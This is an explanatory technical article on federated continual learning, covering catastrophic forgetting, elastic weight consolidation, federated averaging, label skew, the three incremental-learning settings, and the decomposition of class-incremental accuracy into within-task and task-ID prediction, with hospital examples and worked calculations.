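# Task-incremental and class-incremental learning in federated settings

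## Learning in sequence and learning across clients

Federated continual learning trains one shared model on data that arrive over time and stay with whoever collected them. Hospitals are the usual example. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes hundreds of hospitals that are training a model together to diagnose infectious diseases, without exchanging patient records, when COVID-19 appears. The model must learn to recognise the new disease and still diagnose the older ones as well as before, while new hospitals join, some with hardly any data on the older diseases. Pooling all the records would turn this into an ordinary training problem, but *FedMedICL* (Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues, 2024) points out that institutional policies and slow access procedures hinder this.

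*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) describes a small simulation that divided the patients in a public collection of Stanford Hospital chest X-rays among four simulated sites. The sites trained over three periods, using only images from the current period. They labelled six findings, such as fluid around the lungs, in the first period, added pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue in the second, and added lung lesions and an enlarged central chest in the third. Each period is a *task*, a step in a learning sequence that has its own training data and its own set of classes, called the task's *label set*.

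When the sites trained on one task after another with no protection against forgetting, the shared model finished with a score of 80.4, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking of patients scores 100. It had lost 9.7 points on the earlier tasks. A reference model with access to all the images throughout reached 86.8. Sites that shared nothing but used two of the remedies described below averaged 83.1, which was better than the unprotected shared model. All the images come from one hospital, and real hospitals probably differ more than these four sites do. The model also gives a separate yes or no for each finding, whereas most work in this field, including the formulas below, concerns models that pick one class per input.

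### How a classifier learns, and why it forgets

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has two parts. The *feature extractor*, or backbone, makes up nearly all of the network and turns an input into a vector of numbers $h$, the input's *features*. The *head* is the last layer. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and computes a score for that class:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h$$

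The *softmax* function turns the scores of all $C$ classes into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

During training the *cross-entropy loss* compares these probabilities with the correct answer. Write $y_k = 1$ for the correct class $c$ and $y_k = 0$ for every other class. Then

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k = -\log p_c,$$

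which is near zero when the correct class has a probability near one. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss. For the head the direction has a simple form, which Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, use to analyse forgetting:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h$$

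Suppose a classification head has two old classes and one new class, and an image of the new class with features $h$ gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the gradients on the three scores are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. A gradient descent step therefore lowers both old scores and raises the new one. This is the right correction for this image, but the same weights also score every other image. For an old image with features $h'$, from a task whose data are gone, the step changes the score for the first old class by $-0.67\,\eta\,(h \cdot h')$ and the score for the new class by $+0.91\,\eta\,(h \cdot h')$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two images have features in common, so that $h \cdot h'$ is positive, the old image's scores shift towards the new class. With no old images in the training data, no gradient corrects this shift. The loss also changes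 the backbone's weights, so $h'$ itself changes.

The result is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in small networks in 1989, as did Roger Ratcliff in 1990. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recall that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had expected milder forgetting in 1986 because the many small changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but they do not. The network is large enough to hold both tasks, since it learns both when their examples are mixed together. Most experiments therefore use *joint training*, which is training on the data of all tasks at once, as the upper reference point.

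### Measuring forgetting and reducing it

The usual procedure is to test the model on every task so far each time it finishes a new one. Let $a_{t,j}$ be its accuracy on the test data of task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $t$. This accuracy depends on whether the model chooses among the classes of task $j$ alone, as in task-incremental testing, or among all classes seen so far, as in class-incremental testing. Here is an invented run with three tasks, in percent:

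| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | | | 95 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 92 | | 81 |
| After training on task 3 | 48 | 72 | 93 | 71 |

*Final average accuracy* is the mean of the last row over all $T$ tasks:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j} = \frac{48+72+93}{3} = 71$$

*Average forgetting* compares the last row with the best accuracy the model ever had on each earlier task:

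$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le l < T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\right) = \frac{(95-48)+(92-72)}{2} = 33.5$$

The second definition comes from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018). It measures forgetting from the best earlier accuracy because a later task sometimes improves accuracy on an older one. In the paper's example, accuracy on task 1 goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5, so forgetting is 0.3 from the peak, compared with 0.2 from the first result.

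Neither average accuracy nor average forgetting is enough alone. As van de Ven and colleagues observe, a model with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one with the figures reversed, though the first model forgot everything and the second never learned anything new. The second model's average forgetting is zero, so that measure doesn't reveal its failure to learn. Papers also differ in what they average. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also lists average incremental accuracy, the mean of the average accuracies after each task. For the run above it is 82.3 instead of 71, so readers comparing results across papers need to check which of the two each paper reports.

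There are three basic remedies for forgetting. One penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Another, *replay*, mixes stored or generated examples of old classes into the training data of a new task. The third gives each task its own parameters, which later training does not change. This prevents forgetting if the *task identity*, meaning which task an input belongs to, is available to select the right parameters.

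The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns task B, its loss has an extra term:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of parameter $i$ after task A, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $F_i$, the average squared gradient of the loss on A's data, estimates how much the parameter matters for task A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important parameters. On handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, penalizing all parameters equally protected task A but left too little freedom to learn task B, whereas weighting the penalty by $F_i$ allowed both.

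Ten years later, Liu and Chang traced a weakness of EWC to that estimate. For the head, the squared gradient contains the factor $(p_k - y_k)^2$. This factor is 0.16 when the correct class has probability 0.6, but only 0.0001 when the probability is 0.99. The penalty therefore gives less protection to tasks the network has learned better. They fix this by reversing the sign of all scores while computing the importance, which clearly beat the original EWC on image benchmarks with new classes in each task.

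In the chest X-ray simulation, combining two remedies worked better than using either alone. A penalty of this kind raised the final score from 80.4 to 85.0 and cut forgetting from 9.7 to 3.8 points. Replaying stored feature vectors instead of images gave a score of 84.3 and forgetting of 4.1 points. Using both gave 86.2 and 2.0, close to the reference with all the data.

Protecting old classes can slow the learning of new ones. Alhamoud and colleagues simulated COVID-19 spreading through five hospitals at different speeds. Replay kept accuracy on the known conditions stable, but the model was slow to detect COVID-19 in the early stages. Methods that rebalanced the training batches, so that rare classes or patient groups appeared more often, learned to detect COVID-19 quickly but forgot the known conditions.

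### Federated averaging

So far the data could have been in one place. In *federated learning* the data stay where they are and the model travels. Each *client*, here a hospital, trains on its own data, and a *server* combines the results. Most later work builds on *federated averaging*, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed at Google with mobile phones in mind. One exchange between server and clients is a *round*:

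1. The server picks a set $S$ of clients and sends each of them the current global parameters $w$.
2. Each client $k$ in the set starts from $w$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples, in small batches, for one or more passes over its data. It ends up with parameters $w_k$.
3. The clients send their $w_k$ to the server and keep their data.
4. The server replaces $w$ with a weighted average, in which a client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

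$$w \leftarrow \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}\, w_k$$

If one hospital has 300 images and another has 100, and a parameter ends at 0.2 in the first hospital's model and 1.0 in the second's, the parameter's new global value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4.

If every client took part and made just one gradient step on all its data, this average would equal one gradient step on the pooled data. Clients make many steps per round because communication is the bottleneck, so the equality fails. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gave a bad network, but averaging two trained from the same starting point on different data gave one better than either. FedAvg uses a shared starting point, since all clients in a round start from the same $w$.

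Even when records stay local, model updates, the fact of taking part and the model's outputs can all leak private information, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*.

### Label skew

*Label skew* is a difference between clients in which classes they hold and in what proportions, as when a children's hospital and a cancer centre see different diseases. It does harm through the same gradient that causes forgetting. A client with only two classes lowers its model's scores for all the other classes during its local steps. The server then averages models that have each lost some accuracy on the classes their client lacks.

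McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting 60,000 handwritten digits by label, cutting them into 200 blocks and giving each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had images of only two digits. With five local passes in batches of ten, a small network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when each client had a random mixture of digits.

Later benchmarks need something more gradual, and usually take it from the *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class proportions $q$ from

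$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p),$$

where $p$ holds the class proportions of the whole dataset and $\alpha > 0$ is the concentration. With a very large $\alpha$ every client has the proportions $p$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. Accuracy dropped sharply at low $\alpha$, to 30.1% in the most skewed settings, against 86.0% for training on pooled data. Much of the loss turned out to be avoidable: with momentum on the server, a running sum that smooths the updates from round to round, accuracy in those settings rose to 76.9%.

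A value of $\alpha$ means little without the formula that uses it. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1})$, with a vector of ones in place of $p$, and treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe skew. With ten equally common classes, Hsu and colleagues' formula gives each class a concentration of $\alpha/10$, so 0.5 in the newer notation matches 5 in theirs. These formulas imply that at $\alpha = 0.5$, two random images from the same client share a class 25% of the time under the newer formula and 70% of the time under Hsu and colleagues' formula, compared with 10% in an even mixture.

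Another common method draws, for each class, the share of its data that goes to each client. This also gives some clients more data than others. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), which uses this method, clients hold only two or three classes at $\alpha = 0.05$ and a more balanced mixture at $\alpha = 5$.

When tasks also arrive in sequence, a shared model can lose accuracy in two ways. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Continual Learning for Edge-AI*, distinguish forgetting between tasks, described above, from forgetting within a task, which affects a client that misses a training round. The new average includes the other clients' updates but not its own, so a hospital that was offline for a day can receive a model that performs worse on its own patients than its previous one, even though no new disease has appeared at any hospital.

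## Three settings, told apart by what is known at test time

Papers on continual learning have not always stated whether the model receives the task identity at test time, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2018) mention a method with a large reported gain over its predecessors, but the method always received the task identity and the predecessors did not. To make such comparisons fairer, van de Ven and Tolias sorted test conditions into three settings, whose names the field has since adopted: task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning.

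The exact definitions come from van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*. They write each example as an input $x$, a task identity $c$ and a label $y$ that has a meaning only inside its task, such as "first class" or "second class". If $\mathcal{X}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ are the sets of possible inputs, task identities and within-task labels, each setting requires the model to learn a different function:

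| Setting | Function to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Learning the piano, then the violin, where it is always clear which instrument to play |
| Domain-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ | Learning to drive in one kind of weather, then in another |
| Class-incremental | $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$ | Learning cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and telling all four apart |

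In the class-incremental setting, the task and label together identify one class among all the classes seen so far. For example, the second class of the first task is the dog. A model can therefore also learn to map inputs directly to the full list of classes, and most class-incremental models do. Such a model doesn't output the task separately, but the correct class determines the task.

### The same digits under all three

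Split MNIST, a popular toy benchmark, divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Suppose a model has trained on all five tasks and the test image shows a 3. In task-incremental testing, the model receives the image with the label "task 2" and chooses between the digits 2 and 3. In domain-incremental testing, it receives only the image and decides whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental testing, it also receives only the image but chooses among all ten digits.

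The heads differ less than one might expect. In the experiments of the 2022 paper, the domain-incremental head had two output units, which all five tasks shared. The task-incremental and class-incremental heads both had ten, one per digit, and differed only in which units were *active*. The softmax runs over the active set $A$ and gives every other class a probability of zero:

$$p_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } k \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

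For class-incremental learning, $A$ contains all ten digits, or only those seen so far (the choice made little difference). For task-incremental learning, $A$ contains the two digits of the current task. This is equivalent to giving each task its own small head, hence the name *multi-head*. A *single-head* model uses one head for all tasks.

*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) describes a model that has learned the first four tasks and then sees a 1, which it may mistake for a 7 because it saw 7s more recently. With invented scores of 1 for the digit 0, 3 for the 1, 4 for the 7 and 0 for the other five digits, the softmax over all eight gives the 7 a probability of 0.66 and the 1 only 0.24. Over just 0 and 1, the first task's digits, the 1 gets 0.88. The network and its scores are the same in both tests, so the narrower test can't show that the 7 now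 scores higher than the 1.

The mask can also differ between training and testing. Farquhar and Gal trained a single-head model with all classes active and switched off the other tasks' outputs only at test time. EWC had kept only the most recent task without that mask, but with it EWC did about as well as a method that replayed generated examples. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, instead activated only the classes in the current batch during training, and all classes at test time. This raised class-incremental accuracy on Split MNIST from about 20% to about 50%. They call this the labels trick, and it uses no extra information because the batch's labels already show which classes the model is learning.

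Only the mask at test time requires the task identity of the test image. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) therefore defines the settings by what is known at test time, not by the shape of the head. A single-head network can still use the task identity elsewhere, for example by switching off a different random subset of its hidden units for each task.

### Disjoint label sets and a hidden task

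In Split MNIST no digit occurs in two tasks, so the label sets are disjoint. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, includes disjoint label sets in the definition of class-incremental learning, along with hidden task identity. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), who independently arrived at nearly the same three settings in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, instead distinguish *task*-incremental learning by its disjoint output spaces. Readers can easily confuse disjoint label sets with disjoint output spaces.

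The settings differ in whether tasks share classes and whether the model receives the task identity at test time. These two properties can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them with Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST. Every Permuted MNIST task contains all ten digits, with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way specific to that task.

| | Same label set in every task | Disjoint label sets |
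|---|---|---|
| **Task identity given** | Task-incremental; Permuted MNIST with the shuffle known, 10 possible answers | Task-incremental; Split MNIST with the pair known, 2 possible answers |
| **Task identity hidden** | Domain-incremental; Permuted MNIST with the shuffle unknown, 10 possible answers | Class-incremental; Split MNIST with the pair unknown, 10 possible answers |

When tasks have disjoint label sets, knowing the task identity reduces the number of possible answers, here from ten digits to two. With a shared label set, the number stays the same, and the identity helps only by showing which parameters to use. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) treats the two cases as one. If a model answers "second class" and knows that the image comes from task 4, a lookup is enough to identify the digit as 7.

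When the identity is hidden, the label sets determine how much its absence costs. If all tasks have the same classes, the model can leave the task undecided and add up the possibilities, as *Continual learning via probabilistic exchangeable sequence modelling* (2025) proposes. In simplified notation:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the input comes from task $t$. The paper estimates it from how likely $x$ would be as the next example after that task's training data, and assumes that $x$ comes from one of the tasks seen so far. If the label sets are disjoint, each class belongs to only one task, so no sum over tasks is needed and predicting the class also identifies the task.

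An invented case shows the difference. A model that has learned the first two tasks of Split MNIST gives an untidy digit a probability of 0.6 of coming from task 1 and 0.4 of coming from task 2. Within task 1 it would favour the 0 over the 1 by 0.6 to 0.4, and within task 2 the 3 over the 2 by 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying gives:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

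The class-incremental answer is 0, the most probable digit, but the domain-incremental answer is "odd", because 1 and 3 have a combined probability of 0.56. Given that the image came from task 2, the model would answer 3.

Permuted MNIST can also be made class-incremental by requiring the model to predict the permutation as well as the digit. Wortsman and colleagues point out that with five permutations, the model then chooses among 50 classes instead of 10.

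### Cases that strain the definitions

All three definitions specify what information the model has at test time, not during training. In class-incremental learning, the model usually has the task identity during training. This would be hard to withhold when label sets are disjoint, because a batch of 2s and 3s can only come from one task. When tasks share classes, the labels don't reveal the task, so van de Ven and colleagues advise that reports of domain-incremental experiments state whether the model had task identities or boundaries during training. This matters for EWC, which needs to know when each task ends because it computes its importance estimates $F_i$ at that point. Providing the task identity only at test time would be pointless, because the model would have learned nothing that the identity could be used to select.

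Sometimes the input alone is enough to identify the task, as when one task consists of chest X-rays and another of skin photographs. The 2022 paper counts such cases as task-incremental because its criterion is whether the task is always clear to the algorithm, with or without a task label. The border between settings is therefore a matter of degree and can depend on the algorithm. Permuted MNIST normally counts as domain-incremental when the algorithm isn't told which permutation was used. Yet the method of Wortsman and colleagues, which keeps a separate subnetwork for each task, could often identify the correct permutation among 2,500 with a single gradient step. Good results on such data are weak evidence about tasks that resemble each other, so Farquhar and Gal want test sequences in which new inputs sometimes look like old classes, as a 7 can look like a 1.

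In Split MNIST, the digits 0 and 2 are one class in the domain-incremental version, where both count as even, and two classes in the class-incremental version. Both versions use the same images in the same order, so the benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the setting. The same ambiguity could arise in a hospital. If doctors label the first COVID-19 scans "pneumonia", an existing class takes on a new appearance and the problem is domain-incremental. Creating a new category for those scans would make it class-incremental.

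A class that returns in a later task is harder to handle. Suppose the digit 1 appears with 0 in the first task and with 7 in the sixth. If the model predicts a task and a label within it, the 1 is both "second class of task 1" and "first class of task 6", so the model could recognise the digit and still give the wrong pair. Mapping inputs directly to the list of classes avoids this because the 1 keeps the same output unit throughout. The 2022 paper also permits treating each class as its own task, which makes a returning 1 a repeat of an old task. Benchmarks seldom contain returning classes, but they would be common across hospitals that see the same diseases at different times.

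### Streams without sharp boundaries

The 2019 preprint assumed that training data arrive in clearly separated tasks. It stated that without clear boundaries between tasks, the three settings no longer apply and the problem becomes less structured and potentially much harder. Zeno and colleagues had already distinguished two ways boundaries can disappear. One task can fade gradually into the next, so that for a while the model gets samples from both, or the data can change continuously, like images of cheetahs that slowly turn into cats.

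The 2022 paper extends the settings to such cases by separating two things that a sequence of tasks combines. The *context set* is the collection of distributions $\mathcal{D}_c$ from which data can come. "Context" is the authors' word for a task, which they chose because "task" had acquired too many meanings. The *data stream* is the series of steps $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ in which data actually arrive. Example $i$ of step $t$ comes from a mixture:

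$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} p_c^{t,i}\, \mathcal{D}_c$$

Here $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that the example comes from context $c$. In ordinary Split MNIST, this probability is 1 for one pair of digits and 0 for the others, and the pairs are presented one after another. If the probabilities for the first and second pairs are 0.7 and 0.3 in one step, then 0.3 and 0.7 in the next, there is no longer a clear boundary between the two tasks. If the probability goes back to 1 for an earlier pair, that task is repeated.

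In each case, the model can still be tested on which digit of a known pair an image shows, whether the digit is even or odd, or which of the ten digits it is. The three functions are defined on the set of contexts, which stays the same however the stream mixes them. If one class gradually changes into another, such as cheetahs into cats, the contexts themselves have to be continuous, and the sum over contexts becomes an integral. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues wrote that they knew of no systematic study of continuous contexts.

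The 2022 framework also allows several kinds of change at once, each with its own setting. A hospital that adds diseases while replacing its scanners would face a class-incremental problem with the diseases and probably a domain-incremental one with the scanners. The 2024 chapter tries to clear up a confusion between two similar terms. *Task-based* learning means that training data arrive one task at a time, as in most class-incremental experiments, whereas *task-incremental* learning means that the model is given the task identity at test time.

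### Is a known task too easy?

Farquhar and Gal argued in 2018 that tests with a known task identity are easier and less relevant to applications. If the task is always known, one could usually train a separate classifier for each task, which would generally do better and make continual learning unnecessary. In their example, a Mars rover that can reliably tell rock from dust could learn one way of driving for each and switch between them. They also argued that a known identity makes weak methods look better than they are, as the masking experiment above shows.

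The 2022 paper accepts the premise and draws a different conclusion from it. Since separate networks forget nothing, preventing forgetting shouldn't count as success in task-incremental learning. A method succeeds if it beats separate networks of the same total size, and for that it has to use what it learned in one task to do better in another. Most papers had set the bar lower, at a single network trained on one task after another with no protection. The authors tested both bars on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks. Task-incremental accuracies were:

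| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 61.4 |
| Different hidden units switched off for each task | 69.9 |
| EWC | 76.3 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.4 |
| **Separate networks** | **76.8** |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 79.1 |

Every method beat the unprotected network by a wide margin, but of the eight tested (the table leaves out three), only Learning without Forgetting and brain-inspired replay beat separate networks. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in the old classes' outputs, measured on the new task's images. Brain-inspired replay trains on generated feature vectors of old classes and uses extra parameters for the generator. EWC and stored replay fell short of the separate networks by less than a point. The separate networks also had some help, since they shared frozen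 early layers pretrained on other photographs.

Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021), in *Model Zoo*, had found a larger gap. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and trained a very small network on each, with 2.4 million weights in all. The networks averaged 90.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the best earlier method they listed, which used 11.5 million weights. On a harder division, with one task for each of the dataset's 20 broad categories, the small networks reached 69.1%, compared with 55.2% for a federated method called FedWeIT. The FedWeIT figure comes from the FedWeIT paper, so the conditions probably differed.

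Many of the earlier methods had also been trained with only one pass over the data. With one pass, the small networks dropped to 71.6%, still ahead of the other methods listed, but larger separate networks reached only 50.4%. The score to beat therefore depends on network size and training time, and a fair comparison has to hold both fixed.

Sharing a model across tasks is hard because tasks can compete. Ramesh and Chaudhari trained one network jointly on growing numbers of CIFAR-100's categories and tracked its accuracy on one of them, large man-made outdoor things. Joint training with 11 categories improved accuracy, but adding the twelfth lowered it sharply, the fourteenth raised it, and the seventeenth lowered it again. Their theory explains this as a trade-off in which each extra task adds training data but also pulls the shared model away from the one best suited to the original task.

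Model Zoo adds one network per step and trains it on the new task and a few old tasks, favouring old tasks that the existing networks fit badly. At test time it receives the task's identity and averages the predictions of the networks trained on that task. On 100 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, its accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 86.3% for separate networks and 90.8% for a single network trained jointly on all tasks.

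However, Model Zoo keeps all the old data, and much of its advantage depends on that. With small networks and only a tenth of the old data, it was still 8 points better than small separate networks on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, but only 2 points better on the ImageNet classes and slightly worse on the 20-task division. Separate networks are therefore a serious competitor where a hospital has to delete old records, provided the task identity is available when a patient's image arrives.

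## Class-incremental accuracy as two predictions

Suppose a model has learned cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and the test image shows a cat. If the cat's score is the highest of the four, it is also higher than the dog's. The reverse doesn't hold, as with the digit 1 that scored above the 0 but below the 7 in the earlier example. For an image whose true class $c$ belongs to the label set $Y_k$ of task $k$,

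$$z_c > z_j \ \text{ for all classes } j \neq c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_c > z_j \ \text{ for all } j \in Y_k,\ j \neq c$$

If a model classifies an image correctly without the task identity, it also does so when given the task identity. For fixed weights, task-incremental accuracy is therefore never below class-incremental accuracy, whatever the data or training method.

The gap between task-incremental and class-incremental accuracy can be large. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and tested HAT (hard attention to the task). HAT learns which neurons each task needs and blocks later training from changing them, so it forgets almost nothing. Its accuracy was 84.0% with the task identity and 41.1% without it. In the 42.9% of images that make up the difference, the right class scored higher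 than the nine others in its task but lower than a class from another task.

These two figures also limit how often HAT's highest score fell in the right task. It did so for the 41.1% of images that HAT classified correctly without the task identity, and it may also have done so for some or all of the 16.0% that HAT got wrong even with the task identity. HAT therefore picked the right task for between 41.1% and 57.1% of the images.

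The inequality applies only to two tests of the same model. In the same experiments, OWM reached 59.6% with the task identity, while an improved version of HAT reached 63.3% without it.

### The decomposition

Kim and colleagues expressed the same idea in probabilities. Let $X_{k,j}$ be the set of all inputs that show class $j$ of task $k$, and $X_k$ the set of all inputs that belong to task $k$. The theory makes two assumptions:

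1. No input belongs to two classes of the same task: $X_{k,j} \cap X_{k,j'} = \emptyset$ for $j \neq j'$.
2. No input belongs to two tasks: $X_k \cap X_{k'} = \emptyset$ for $k \neq k'$.

Only one term of the earlier sum over tasks then remains, so the probability of a class is a product:

$$P(x \in X_{k,j}) = \underbrace{P(x \in X_{k,j} \mid x \in X_k)}_{\text{within-task prediction}} \;\times\; \underbrace{P(x \in X_k)}_{\text{task-ID prediction}}$$

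*Within-task prediction* means choosing the class given the right task, which is exactly what task-incremental testing measures. *Task-ID prediction* means choosing the task.

In the cat example, suppose the scores are 2.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog, 2.5 for cow and 0.1 for horse. A softmax over each task's two scores gives the within-task probabilities. The probability of each task is its share of the total $\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which for task 1 is 9.04 out of 22.33.

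| | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within its task | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| Probability of its task | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Product | 0.331 | 0.074 | 0.546 | 0.050 |

The products equal the probabilities from one softmax over all four scores. The model answers "cat" when it is given the task and "cow" when it isn't.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write $H_{WP}$, $H_{TP}$ and $H_{CIL}$ for the cross-entropy losses ($-\log p$ of the right answer) of the within-task, task-ID and class-incremental predictions. For the cat image they are 0.201, 0.904 and, up to rounding, their sum, 1.106. Theorem 1 of the paper gives this as a bound, though its proof shows that the two losses add up exactly:

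$$H_{WP}(x) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ H_{TP}(x) \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_{CIL}(x) \le \epsilon + \delta$$

Good within-task and task-ID predictions are therefore sufficient for good class-incremental prediction. By Theorem 4, they are also necessary. If $H_{CIL}(x) \le \eta$, then the model yields a within-task prediction and a task-ID prediction whose losses are also at most $\eta$. In the example, 0.331 is the product of two numbers no greater than 1, so neither can be below 0.331.

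Both results concern the loss, and a lower loss doesn't always change the predicted class. Raising the probability of task 1 from 0.405 to 0.52 would cut the cat image's loss from 1.106 to 0.855, but the model would still predict "cow", by 0.440 to 0.425, because "cow" has a higher probability within its task than "cat" has within task 1. The model predicts "cat" only when the probability of task 1 is above 0.529.

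### Recognising inputs from other tasks

If a model keeps a separate part for each task, it can infer the task by checking which part recognises the input. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the problem of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. For a part trained only on cats and dogs, a cow is such an input.

Let $P'_k(x)$ be the probability, according to the detector for task $k$, that input $x$ belongs to that task. Its loss $H_{OOD,k}$ is $-\log P'_k(x)$ if $x$ does belong to task $k$ and $-\log(1 - P'_k(x))$ if it doesn't. Theorem 2 connects these losses with task-ID prediction in both directions. A model that predicts the task with loss at most $\delta$ can use its task probabilities as detectors, and each detector's loss is then at most $\delta$ too. In the other direction, dividing each detector's output by the sum of all of them gives task probabilities.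 If each detector's loss is at most $\delta_k$ and the input belongs to task $k_0$, then

$$H_{TP}(x) \le e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as all the detectors' losses go to zero. Combined with Theorem 1, this inequality implies that $H_{CIL}(x)$ is at most $\epsilon$ plus the same right-hand side (Theorem 3).

Task predictions get worse as tasks accumulate, even if the detectors stay equally good, because each detector's output is divided by the sum over all tasks. Suppose the right task's detector gives an image a probability of 0.9 and every other detector gives it 0.1. With two tasks, the right task gets a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. With ten tasks it gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5, and with a hundred only 0.08.

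*Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) reports that picking the task whose classifier is most confident works poorly, because cross-entropy training makes networks highly confident even on unfamiliar inputs. A softmax over cat and dog must also give one of them at least 0.5, even when the image shows a cow. To address this, the paper runs several altered copies of the image through each task's classifier and averages the predictions, conjecturing that a classifier's predictions will disagree across the copies when the image comes from another task. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead gives each task's head an extra "unknown" class and trains it on a few stored images from other tasks.

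Detecting other tasks' inputs is easier than detecting everything unfamiliar. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, call the easier problem closed-world detection and show that ordinary class-incremental learning needs only this. They also extend the theorems to inputs from outside all the tasks, by adding an imaginary task for the unknown with probability

$$P(\text{unknown}) = \frac{\prod_k (1 - P'_k)}{\sum_k P'_k + \prod_k (1 - P'_k)}$$

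Suppose the detectors for two tasks give an image of a frog scores of 0.10 and 0.05. Without the extra "unknown" task, normalising would give task 1 a probability of 0.67, although both scores are low. With the extra task, "unknown" gets 0.85. A hospital model needs to be able to return "unknown" when a patient has a disease it wasn't trained on.

### Does better detection raise accuracy?

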